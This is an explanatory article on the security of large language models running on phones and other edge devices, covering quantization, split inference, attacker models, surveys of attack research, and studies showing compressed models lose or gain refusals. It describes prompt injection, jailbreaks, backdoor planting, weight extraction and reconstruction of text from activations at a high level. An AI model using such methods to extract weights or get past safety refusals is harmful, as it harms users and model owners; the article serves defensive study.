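# Security of Large Language Models on Edge Devices: Attack Vectors and Research Gaps

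## What an edge language model is and who might attack it

An edge language model is a large language model that runs wholly or partly on a device near its user or data source, such as a phone, a car, a factory gateway or a small office server. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one short piece at a time. Most people use one by sending their text to a cloud service, which runs the model in a data center and returns the answer. An edge deployment moves some or all of that work onto hardware the provider does not control. Security then means protecting the user's data and device as well as the model, which its owner may have spent heavily to train and now distributes in copies.

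Such deployments are now ordinary. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training, also called weights) by 2026. Google also intends the small versions of its Gemma 4 models for Raspberry Pi boards and NVIDIA's Jetson computers, as Shrivastava reports in *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC*.

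### One request on a phone

When a user asks a phone assistant to summarize an email from a stranger, the assistant joins the user's request, the email and the developer's standing instructions into one text. A tokenizer splits that text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Apple (2025) gives the vocabulary size as 150,000 in the technical report on its phone and server models. Special tokens may mark where the email begins, but the model processes the stranger's words with the same arithmetic as the user's.

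The model reaches the phone as a file containing its weights and a description of the calculations to perform with them. Developers package it for a particular runtime, the software that loads the file, reserves memory and assigns each calculation to a processor. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of security research on mobile AI, lists LiteRT, Core ML and ExecuTorch as common formats. The runtime can use the phone's ordinary processor or an accelerator, a processor built for parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processor (NPU).

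The model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, which is a list of 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta released for edge use. Each layer updates the vectors and passes them to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are called activations. Each layer also computes a key and a value for every token, two more sets of numbers that let later tokens use information from earlier ones. The runtime stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The runtime picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again until the summary is complete. The tokenizer then turns the tokens back into words.

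Throughout this process, the phone's memory holds the weights, the prompt, the activations and the cache. The last three contain the content of the email in some form. How well the phone protects this data depends on how the assistant is built. An app can ship its own model file and load it like any other resource. On supported Android phones, it can instead call AICore, a system service that holds Google's Gemini Nano model and runs it for all apps. According to Google, AICore has no direct internet access, downloads its models through a separate open-source component, isolates each request from the others and stores no record of inputs or outputs.

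The operating system enforces those rules, so they hold only while it remains secure. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides stronger separation through a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe how developers can run a whole model inside a TEE, keep it entirely outside, or protect only selected layers or weights. Limited memory and limited access to accelerators usually prevent them from putting everything inside.

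### Why models have to shrink or split

Memory is scarce outside the TEE too. The weights of a model take up

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

and the cache takes up

cache memory in bytes = 2 × batch × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

The 2 stands for keys and values. The batch is the number of texts the model processes at once, normally one on a phone. An attention head is one of several parallel lookups that a layer makes over the earlier tokens. A key-value head is a set of keys and values for these lookups, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector.

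Llama 3.2 3B has about 3.2 billion parameters, so its weights need 6.4 GB at 16 bits and 1.6 GB at 4 bits. The file sizes in PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-3B Files* fit the larger figure: 4.6 and 1.4 GB, or about 6.4 billion bytes if the listing counts in binary gigabytes. For the cache, a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists 28 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128 for a model built on the same base. A conversation of 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per number then takes

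2 × 1 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 8,192 × 2 = 939,524,096 bytes,

or about 0.94 GB. That is some 115 kilobytes for every token. At the 131,072 tokens that the configuration allows, the cache alone would fill 15 GB, more than twice the space of the 16-bit weights.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula but multiplies by the number of attention heads. That is correct for models in which each head has its own keys and values. In Llama 3.2 3B, 24 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the formula overstates the cache size threefold.

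At 16 bits, this fairly small model needs more than 7.3 GB for its weights and cache. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB, which the model must share with the operating system and the user's other apps, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) notes. To make the model fit, developers usually reduce its precision.

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. A common scheme divides a weight x by a scale s, rounds the result, adds an offset z and clips the sum to the range that the bits allow:

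q = clip(round(x ÷ s) + z).

Four bits allow 16 values, for instance −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.1 and no offset, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2, and the runtime later treats it as 0.2. Apple uses 2 bits per weight, which leaves four possible values and would bring 3 billion parameters to about 0.75 GB. To limit the loss of accuracy, Apple applies the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it.

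Actual footprints are larger than the formula predicts. Huang, Li and colleagues measured 2.10 GB for Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits, though the weights alone should take 1.6 GB. The runtime needs working space, for which they allow 15 to 25 percent, and 4-bit packages commonly keep some weights at higher precision. Published sizes for the same model can differ far more. For the two phone versions of Gemma 4, The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives 1.3 and 2.5 GB, while Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 and 5.9 GB. Neither article explains its figures. Different bit widths or packaging would produce such a gap, so readers need to know which file the tester used to interpret a security test of "Gemma 4 on a phone".

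Smaller weights also tend to speed up generation, because the processor has to fetch them from memory for each new token. But Huang, Li and colleagues found that quantizing Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B to 4 bits slowed it from 43 to 96 milliseconds per token on an NVIDIA T4, a data-center GPU. They attributed the slowdown to extra computation introduced by quantization.

Pruning removes weights, attention heads or whole layers that seem to contribute little. Removing a layer saves memory directly, but setting scattered weights to zero saves memory only if the file format and the processor can skip the zeros. Developers can also shrink the key-value cache. In Apple's phone model, the last 37.5 percent of layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, which cuts the cache by the same percentage.

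One small model rarely does every job well, and storing a separate copy for each task would waste the space saved by making the model small. An adapter avoids this by adding a small set of weights that specializes the model while its original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, the best-known kind, the change to a large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B × A. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, a full update has 9.4 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 16 have 98,304, about one percent as many. A diagram in Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation places LoRA inside AICore, next to the model and the safety features.

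All of these methods produce a model that differs from the one its developer first trained and tested, and its safety behavior can differ too.

The alternative to shrinking a model is split inference, in which two or more machines each run some of the layers and exchange activations. If a phone runs the first few layers of Llama 3.2 3B and a server runs the rest, the phone sends 3,072 numbers per token, or about 6 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A 500-token email becomes roughly 3 megabytes of vectors. A capable attacker can often recover the text from these vectors, even though no readable text crosses the network.

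### Where the model runs

In the simplest deployment, the model runs entirely on one device. For example, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Google built a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the Pixel's Tensor chip and that apps can use it without contacting a server.

A second kind of deployment splits one model across several local devices. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 needs about 15.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for a computer with 12 GB. Two such computers on a home or office network could each hold half the layers.

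The third arrangement combines the device and the cloud in one of two ways. They may split a single model between them, as above, or the phone may run a small model and send harder requests in full to a larger model elsewhere. Apple uses the second approach. The Decoder describes a "System Orchestrator" that routes each query to a local or a cloud model. Apple's most capable local model requires 12 GB of memory, and on less capable hardware many features work only through Apple's servers. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question may therefore send their data to different places, probably without noticing.

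This is one effect of a heterogeneous environment, in which devices differ in processors, memory, operating systems, inference software and security features. In August 2026, Google's documentation listed only seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, four from the Pixel 11 series and three Samsung foldables (Li, 2026, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*). Keverenge (2026) observes in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* that access to such features now depends less on the Android version than on the phone's hardware. An environment is dynamic when devices, connections, workloads and model versions change while the system is in use. AICore handles updates to Gemini Nano, so an app may start calling a new model even though its developer has changed nothing. When several devices share a model, someone may carry a laptop that holds half the layers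 out of the building while the model is generating an answer.

### What local operation improves and what it exposes

Security is one reason to run a model locally. A prompt that never leaves the phone cannot leak from a provider's logs, and an intruder who breaks into one phone gets one person's data rather than the prompts of everyone who uses a shared cloud service. A local model also keeps working without an internet connection.

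These gains have limits. Gemma 4's phone app can use tools such as Wikipedia search and interactive maps, and a live search has to send its query off the device even if the model runs entirely on the phone. A cloud provider can count queries, spot repeated attempts at abuse and block an account, but an attacker can query a local copy for hours unobserved. The absence of stored requests protects the user's privacy, but it also leaves investigators less to examine after an attack.

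The largest new exposure is the model file. Cloud customers see only a model's answers. Edge customers, honest or not, hold the weights.

### The attackers

Huang, Zheng and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. An input-level attacker controls some of the data that the model processes, but leaves the model and the device alone. A model-level attacker has the model file and can copy, study or alter it. An execution-level attacker observes or interferes with the running computation, for instance by reading memory after the runtime has decrypted the weights, or by using a side channel. A side channel is information that leaks from the timing, power use or other physical behavior of a computation.

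How realistic each kind of access is depends mostly on who owns the device. Attackers who own the phone can unpack an app, attach debugging tools and measure power use at leisure. This makes access to the model file and its execution realistic, although encryption and TEEs can make both laborious. These attackers also control the inputs, but that harms nobody directly. They can gain the model itself or use it to practise attacks on other customers. Those customers have the same file, so an input that misleads the attacker's copy has a good chance of misleading theirs.

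A victim's phone is much harder to reach at those levels. To alter the file or watch the computation, the attacker must first compromise the phone or persuade its owner to install a doctored app. An intruder with full control of the operating system could often read the email directly, without attacking the model. Stolen phones and unattended roadside gateways are intermediate cases, since the attacker has physical access to someone else's device.

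Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider control over inputs "less practical" than access to the model file, because users normally decide what goes into the system. That is fair for most of the work they survey, which concerns image recognition, where an attacker has to get something in front of the victim's camera. It does not fit an assistant that summarizes email, because anyone who knows the address can put text into the model without touching the phone. Huang, Zheng and colleagues say themselves that research has concentrated on vision, and they list prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in such text steer the model, among the risks that on-device language models add. When the target is a victim's own phone, the first attacker to expect is one who controls inputs.

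Split deployments add a network attacker, who needs no access to the phone. Huang, Li and colleagues describe two versions: an eavesdropper who intercepts the activations in transit, and a malicious operator of the server that receives them. Ordinary encryption of the connection stops the eavesdropper but not the operator, whose server must decrypt the activations to run the remaining layers. Keeping the activations from the operator requires a TEE or special cryptography. When several local devices share a model, whoever controls any one of them is in the same position as the server operator.

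## What existing research covers and why little of it concerns language models

Surveys of edge AI regularly describe its security as under-researched, which is broadly true of language models running on phones and other small devices. However, researchers have spent years attacking the image classifiers inside phone apps, and a large separate literature covers attacks on language models wherever they run. Few studies address both subjects together, and those that do cover some kinds of attack far more than others.

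### Seventeen attack papers

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, counted the papers on attacks and defenses for models that run on small devices. Theirs is a systematic review, a survey with explicit search terms and selection rules that others can check. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from January 2019 to December 2025. A paper came up if its title, abstract or keywords contained at least one term from each of three groups:

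- a setting: "mobile AI", "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers), "edge inference", "on-device inference" or "on-device model"
- a method: "neural network", "deep learning" or "machine learning"
- a threat, such as "attack", "backdoor" or "model theft", or, in a second search, a protection, such as "defense", "TEE" or "obfuscation".

The search for attacks returned 192 records and the search for defenses 80, for a total of 260 without duplicates. The reviewers wanted experiments on inference, the stage at which a trained model processes new input. They ruled out cloud systems and federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model. They discarded 170 records based on the title and abstract and another 29 after reading the full text. That left 61 papers, 17 on attacks and 44 on defenses.

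Six of the 17 papers describe adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that the model misjudges it. Four are about stealing models, two about physical leakage, two about private data, two about tampering, and one about draining the battery. Going by the review's table and summaries, none of the 17 targets a language model.

The largest study extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. REOM, a tool from 2024, converts the model files in phone apps back into a form that supplies gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how each change to an input would change the output. Attacks with gradients succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for attacks without them. DeepPayload, from 2021, planted backdoors (hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen condition) in the models of 54 of 116 apps. Another team reconstructed recognizable pictures from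 the activations of an image network, even after 42 layers. Some of the app studies took whatever models they found, so they may have included a small text model, but none of the summaries describes an attack on a model that generates text.

The success rates are hard to compare because some are percentages of apps, some of inputs and others of recovered models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that every category contains an attack with at least 93 percent effectiveness. But their summary table lists a peak of 21 percent for the battery attack, and that figure is an increase in power consumption, not a success rate.

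### Defenses that mostly guard the model

The 44 defenses have a different emphasis. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 27 protect intellectual property, mostly by stopping people from copying the model. Ten protect private data, three protect integrity and three guard against physical attacks, which leaves one paper unaccounted for. They give the share for intellectual property as half in their abstract and two thirds in their conclusion, but 27 of 44 is 61 percent. They found no defenses against battery attacks or against adversarial attacks, the largest class among the attacks they reviewed.

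That last finding partly reflects how they searched the literature and classified defenses. Apart from the general word "defense", their search terms for protections concern secrecy (trusted execution, obfuscation, secure inference and differential privacy). The search omits terms such as "robustness" and "adversarial training", which researchers use for making a model resist altered inputs. Huang, Zheng and colleagues, whose survey of mobile AI security appeared two months later, classify some of the same defenses differently. They credit three tools that disguise a model's structure (ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and CustomDLCoder) with hindering adversarial attacks as well as theft, because an attacker who cannot read the model has trouble computing gradients. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list all three only as protection against theft and reverse engineering. Both classifications are defensible,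 because hiding a model makes misleading inputs harder to construct without making the model itself more resistant to them.

Five of the 44 defenses apply to language models, and all five date from 2024 or 2025. CoreGuard and TransLinkGuard scramble the weights so that a copied model is useless without a secret held in a TEE. TEESlice and Smartzone protect the model and some of the data it handles. KV-Shield is the only one that mainly protects the user's conversation, which an eavesdropper on the device could reconstruct from the key-value cache.

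The review's tables are a better source for this count than its prose. The prose describes several systems from 2019 to 2021 as protecting large language models, but the tables list them under ordinary neural networks. One of them, the 2020 system HybridTEE, was evaluated on networks such as GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

The reviewers made other small errors. One of the two privacy attacks identifies people from wearable-sensor data in a federated system, a setting that the selection rules exclude. The reviewers also list a defense called SecureDL, but their reference for it is *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a large-scale study of how poorly apps protect their models. Huang, Zheng and colleagues class the extraction tools from that study as attacks. These errors change the totals by a paper or two but don't affect the overall pattern.

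### What the search was likely to miss

A more serious limit is that the search terms do not include "language model". A paper about language models could still qualify, as five defenses did, but only if it also used the vocabulary of on-device machine learning, and many such papers do not. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers exactly this subject, yet its title and abstract contain none of the five setting terms. The search would probably have missed the paper even if it had appeared in time.

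The review also lists ten earlier surveys, none of them specifically about language models. Yet Friha, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) had already surveyed language models at the edge in *LLM-Based Edge Intelligence*, covering security and trustworthiness among other topics. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had reviewed privacy and security in mobile language models in *A Survey*. Both papers fall within the period that Tsiatsikas and colleagues chose to cover.

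It is also odd that none of the 17 attack papers is from 2025, since eight are from 2024, the search ran to the end of 2025, and the tables include eight defenses from that year. Researchers probably did not stop attacking on-device models, and delays in indexing or a change in vocabulary would better explain the drop. The inclusion rules also require peer review, which excludes new preprints, although the reference list cites several of the included papers as preprints.

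The review is therefore good evidence that attacks on language models are nearly absent from the research tradition that uses the terms "on-device inference" and "TinyML". Its search was not designed to determine whether such attacks appear in other research.

### A second list, with one attack on a language model

Huang, Zheng and colleagues list representative works and report no systematic search, so their counts don't cover all the research either. Their attack table includes 21 distinct papers, only ten of which are among the 17 in the earlier review. This suggests that neither list is near complete.

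One of the 21 attacks, ArrowMatch by Wang and colleagues, targets a language model. It recovers weights that a developer has disguised before handing them to an unprotected accelerator. It does this by comparing the disguised weights with those of the public model the developer started from. Three of the defenses in the survey are for language models: TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ArrowCloak. Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to counter ArrowMatch. All three defenses protect weights, and TZ-LLM and FlexServe also protect data that the model produces while it runs.

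Huang, Zheng and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they write that security assessment outside computer vision "remains unexplored". Their tables include some work on keeping language-model weights secret, but no attacks that work through the content a language model reads or writes.

They name three areas for future work, and all three matter for the assistant that summarizes a stranger's email:

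- On-device training, in which a phone adjusts a model to its owner's data. Existing research on mobile AI assumes that the installed model never changes. Training exposes gradients and weight updates, which can carry information about that data.
- Generative models, which bring prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), as well as the unintended disclosure of information.
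- Agents, which use a model's output to operate apps and system services. A malicious message could then cause an unauthorized action without altering the model file at all.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues want researchers studying agents to look beyond the prompt. They propose recording where each piece of context came from, tying permissions to the user's current task, and requiring confirmation for sensitive operations and a way to undo them. They report no experiments with these proposals.

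### Surveys that start from language models

Surveys that start with language models and examine how to run them at the edge have treated security unevenly. The abstract of *Mobile Edge Intelligence for Large Language Models* (2024) lists caching and delivery, training, and inference as the survey's main topics. It presents privacy as a reason to move models closer to users, but not as a problem the move might create. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Multiple-Large Language Model (Multi-LLM)* (2025) makes trust a central concern, but for systems in which several models work together and must reach reliable decisions.

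Xu and colleagues come closest to the subject. They write that most research on resisting adversarial attacks has assumed powerful computers and left mobile systems "relatively underexplored". They also find no standard security framework for language models on mobile devices, and too little work on sending data securely between phones and the servers that help them. They focus mainly on how phones and servers work together. They cover adversarial attacks, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data), model inversion (reconstructing such data) and side channels. But they present no experiments on phones for any of these, and much of the research they cite is about language models in general.

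In an October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues tested six language models before and after compression, using the same 100 harmful requests each time, and measured how often the models' refusals changed. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that research is thin. They also cite language-model research on hardware faults, on reconstructing private prompts from activations, and on identifying the records used to train an adapter. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, from the same year, adds work on split inference. Even so, Li and colleagues judge the security of efficient edge models to be "substantially less explored" than their performance. Their own experiments ran in PyTorch, a standard research framework, rather than in a phone's runtime, so their results on compressed models are only indirect evidence about devices.

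The table below combines the two lists of attacks with the language-model research that these sources mention. Two papers from Huang, Zheng and colleagues appear in two rows because each describes two kinds of attack. The two surveys classify some papers differently.

| Kind of attack | Papers in Tsiatsikas and colleagues | Papers in Huang, Zheng and colleagues | Language-model research mentioned |
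|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading inputs | 6 | 8 | Prompt injection in applications generally (Xu and colleagues) |
| Theft from files or memory | 4 | 7 | ArrowMatch (Huang, Zheng and colleagues) |
| Side channels | 2 | 2 | None specific to devices |
| Backdoors and tampering | 2 | 5 | Flipped bits in compressed models (Li and colleagues) |
| Exposure of private data | 2 | 0 | Prompt reconstruction; membership inference on adapters (Li and colleagues) |
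| Battery drain and delay | 1 | 1 | None |

"None" in the last column means only that these sources mention nothing, and a search for each kind of attack by name could turn up more. The numbers reflect where researchers have concentrated, not how dangerous an attack is. Still, the two surveys list eight defenses for edge language models, and seven of them protect the weights.

### Why the gap exists

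The best-documented explanation for the small number of language-model defenses is timing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues attribute it to the recent emergence of the field, and they attribute the attention to other neural networks to the wide use of those networks in real products. The dates are consistent with this, since their review covers seven years and every defense for a language model falls in the last two. If timing were the only cause, the gap would close by itself as more phones run capable models.

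Protecting weights may have come first because researchers already had the methods. None of these sources gives this reason, but timing does not explain the order. Researchers had been hiding the weights of image networks in TEEs since at least 2019, and many of the same techniques apply to the weight matrices in a language model. Companies that ship proprietary models also have a commercial reason to want their weights protected. Prompt injection has no close equivalent in image classification, so specialists in phone security could not adapt an existing attack or defense as easily.

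Li and colleagues give another documented reason. Engineers who compress models usually measure accuracy, speed, memory and energy, while security testing happens separately and often only after deployment. The compressed version that users receive can then escape both kinds of scrutiny. This reason and the remark by Xu and colleagues about powerful computers are both expert judgments, and neither group counted papers to support them.

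The sources show that closed hardware and software, a common complaint, make research harder, but not that they caused the research gap. Huang, Zheng and colleagues report that developers' custom encryption and frameworks complicate model extraction, and that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run models inside a TEE across different frameworks and processors. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the study of 200,000 Android apps found that techniques for extracting models from memory or through side channels often worked in the laboratory but failed on real apps. Such difficulties probably discourage research on theft and side channels, but they cannot explain a shortage of research on prompt injection, which a researcher can test by sending an email to a phone.

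The idea that the cost of testing many devices deters researchers is also an inference, but it has some support. The battery attack makes a network produce fewer zeros, so processors that save energy by skipping zeros lose that advantage. Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the attack may have no effect on a processor that never skips them. In the experiments that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarize, the added consumption ranged from 14 to 21 percent, and newer processors proved more vulnerable. A result from one phone is therefore weak evidence about another, and a convincing study needs several. None of these researchers reports that the expense stopped anyone, but it would be a good reason to test models in a common research framework, as Li and colleagues did.

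Attacks on language models are also harder to score. A program can count how often an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but a language model produces free text, so researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Li and colleagues classed an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a short list of words and phrases, such as "sorry" or "illegal". This method is quick, but an answer can contain "illegal" and still give the help requested. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, add that the same input can produce different outputs, which makes conventional software tests a poor fit. This problem affects all language-model research, not just research on phones, so at most it explains why phone-security researchers have been slow to start studying language models.

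Fast-changing software is a weaker explanation for the shortage of research, because many researchers have attacked cloud models, which providers also update frequently. Rao and colleagues list continuous model updates and varied deployment environments among the difficulties of engineering language models, and an update can make a published test out of date.

There is better evidence for the division between research communities, though it is circumstantial. Specialists in on-device security and specialists in language models use different terms, so a search using one field's terms misses surveys that use the other's. Citations between the fields can also be imprecise. To support the claim that language models on phones are vulnerable to side channels, Xu and colleagues cite *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design*, which is about using language models to design hardware.

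## How compressing a model changes its security

Several groups have tested whether compressed models still refuse harmful requests, which developers often assume without checking. They found that compression changes which requests a model refuses, but there is much weaker evidence that it generally makes models refuse fewer requests.

### Rounding and removing weights

Quantization divides each weight by a scale and rounds the result, and the runtime later multiplies the stored value by the same scale. Common formats split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. For example, 4-bit stored values can range from −8 to 7, so a block of four weights whose largest is 0.70 needs a scale of 0.1 for that weight to become 7.

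| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored value | Weight the runtime uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | −1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

A layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For the inputs 1, 2, −1 and 3, the original weights give 1.56 and the rounded weights give 1.40.

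The largest weight also affects the others, because it sets the scale. If it were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 0.4 and the other three weights would become 0.4, 0 and 0.

Pruning by weight size sets the weights closest to zero to zero. Pruning a quarter of the original block removes 0.04 and changes the sum to 1.44. Pruning half of it also removes −0.12, which changes the sum to 1.32. The method relies on small weights contributing little, but in this example 0.04 contributed as much to the sum as −0.12 because it was multiplied by a larger input.

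### Why accuracy can hold while refusals change

Suppose the sum above is a model's score for starting its reply with "Sorry", and "Sure" scores 1.50. The original model starts with "Sorry" and the rounded one with "Sure". If "Sure" had scored 0.50, both models would have started with "Sorry". Small errors matter only when two options have close scores. An accuracy test averages over thousands of questions, most of them unrelated to refusing, so the average can stay the same even if rounding changes the model's closest decisions about harmful requests.

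Refusals may be especially vulnerable to compression. According to earlier research cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), they depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the activations, meaning one pattern across the numbers the model computes internally.

Huang, Li and colleagues add that safety training is a small part of all training, so a pruning method that keeps only the weights important for general language may discard the ones that produce refusals. This is plausible, but one of the papers they cite in support, *Pruning for Protection: Increasing Jailbreak Resistance in Aligned LLMs Without Fine-Tuning*, describes the opposite effect in its title. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't establish whether pruning will make a model refuse more or less often.

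Li and colleagues call the resulting change security drift and define it as

ΔS = |S(f_θ) − S(f_θ̂)|.

Here θ is the original weights, θ̂ is the compressed weights, and f is the model that uses them. L is the model's average error on ordinary tasks, and S is any measurable security property, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The central claim is that L(f_θ) ≈ L(f_θ̂) does not imply ΔS ≈ 0, where ΔS is the change in S after compression. Fine-tuning, a different processor or a flipped memory bit can also change S, but compression is the only intended change in the experiments below.

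The definition uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of drift, which Li and colleagues stress can go either way. If S is a refusal rate, changes can also cancel out. A compressed model that newly refuses ten requests and newly answers ten others has a drift of zero, although 20 outcomes have changed.

### Six models before and after compression

Li and colleagues measured refusal rates and also counted changes in individual responses. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests, comparing each 16-bit original with four compressed versions. One version used 8-bit weights, one used 4-bit weights, and the other two had the smallest 10 percent or 20 percent of weights in the main layers set to zero. The researchers generated at most 64 tokens per response, always taking the most probable next token, and identified refusals with a nine-entry keyword list.

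The first number in each cell below is the percentage of requests whose outcome changed in either direction. The second is the percentage that the original model refused but the compressed version did not.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 / 2 | 21 / 5 | 20 / 9 | 24 / 14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 12 / 8 | 22 / 10 | 18 / 9 | 22 / 10 |
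| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 / 1 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 9 / 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 / 1 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 / 6 | 18 / 9 | 14 / 7 | 12 / 7 |

Compressing Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits changed the outcome for 21 of these 100 harmful requests. In at most 5 cases, the original refused and the compressed version answered. In at least 16, the original answered and the compressed version refused. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a case of "severe degradation". The figure of 5 is an upper limit because the second percentage may refer only to the requests the original refused, which would make the count smaller. The original must also have answered at least 16 of the requests, so it was not very safe before compression.

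Across the whole table, the 24 compressed versions changed 270 outcomes and lost at most 125 refusals, so by the same subtraction at least 145 changes were toward refusal. If both percentages refer to all 100 requests, twelve versions gained more refusals than they lost, six broke even and six lost more than they gained. None of those six is convincing evidence on its own that compression reduces refusals. The most lopsided is Qwen-2.5-7B with 20 percent of its weights pruned, which lost seven refusals and gained two. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. The figure for Llama-3.2-1B, which lost five refusals and gained 16, is about 3 percent, but its net change was toward refusal, and one such result among 24 comparisons is not surprising.

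In Li and colleagues' data, compression makes a model lose some refusals and gain others, which fits instability better than their conclusion that it "systematically degrades guardrails". This instability is still a security problem, because new refusals don't protect against the requests that the model now answers. Developers also can't determine by testing the original model which requests the compressed copy will refuse.

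Their conclusion about size holds only on average. In the three models under 4 billion parameters, 14 percent of outcomes changed, compared with 9 percent in the three larger ones, but Gemma-2-2B had the fewest changes and Mistral-7B was among the models with the most. As a sign of uncertainty about refusing, they also measured entropy, which rises when a model spreads its probability over more possible first tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B at 4 bits, entropy barely moved, although a fifth of the outcomes changed. Their most striking example is Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which refuses to write a phishing email at 16 bits but writes it at 4. This model is not among the six, so they give no measured rate for it.

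### A combined score for security and efficiency

In another paper from the same group, Huang, Li and colleagues tried to put security and efficiency into one number, the Secure Operational Efficiency Score (SOES):

SOES = (accuracy × refusal rate × privacy score) ÷ (energy × memory × latency).

Accuracy comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and latency is the time per generated token. They say that they scale all six quantities to between 0 and 1, but the published scores match the raw figures. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at full precision,

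0.595 × 1.00 × 0.706 ÷ (2.1545 joules × 2.88 GB × 0.0431 seconds) ≈ 1.57.

The refusal rate is based on ten harmful prompts, so each prompt changes it by 10 percentage points. For a model that refuses nine of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 60 to 98 percent. After quantization to 4 bits, Phi-3.5-mini and Granite-4.1-3B each refused one more prompt, Gemma-2-2B refused one fewer, and the other three models refused the same number. These results do not support the paper's claim that quantization "effectively" disables the guardrails of Phi-3.5-mini, which refused two prompts before quantization and three after.

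The efficiency half also has problems. Huang, Li and colleagues estimated energy by multiplying latency by an assumed 50 watts instead of measuring it. Latency therefore counts twice, and a model that runs twice as fast gets four times the score. They ran everything on a T4, a data-center GPU, through Google Colab, so the figures are a poor guide to battery use on a phone. For the privacy score, they placed 30 marker strings in the model's input and measured how well the model predicted them. Because the strings were in the input, the score is weak evidence of what the model memorized in training.

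The paper's score can also differ between runs of apparently equivalent models. The "full precision" version of Llama-3.2-3B is already a 4-bit file, with the same memory use and accuracy as the version in the 4-bit table, but the two score 0.98 and 0.73, mainly because one run was slower.

Even with perfect measurements, multiplying the factors would be questionable. Huang, Li and colleagues want to prevent high accuracy from offsetting poor security, but high efficiency can still offset it. Phi-3.5-mini at 4 bits refuses three of ten harmful prompts and scores 0.47, while Granite at full precision refuses nine and scores 0.37. A developer would do better to set a minimum refusal rate first and compare efficiency only among the models that meet it.

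### Larger tests

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares 45 compressed versions of six models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, with the most precise available version of each model. Some were compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. Others use GGUF, the file format of the popular programs llama.cpp and Ollama. GGUF offers several levels of precision, such as Q4_K_M, which stores most weights at 4 bits and some layers at more.

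In nine of the 45 versions, the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the similarity of its answers to reference texts rose by 8, so a team that checked only quality would have approved it. By contrast, no GGUF version at 4 bits or more changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points, as judged by another language model.

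A second judge model agreed with the first on 90 percent of 11,470 answers, but Kadadekar used no human labels. The study also bears on the results of Li and colleagues, because the refusal rate from keyword matching differed from the judge's by 65 percentage points for one version of Mistral-7B. Keyword counts can therefore be badly wrong for some models, and a table of flips does not show these errors.

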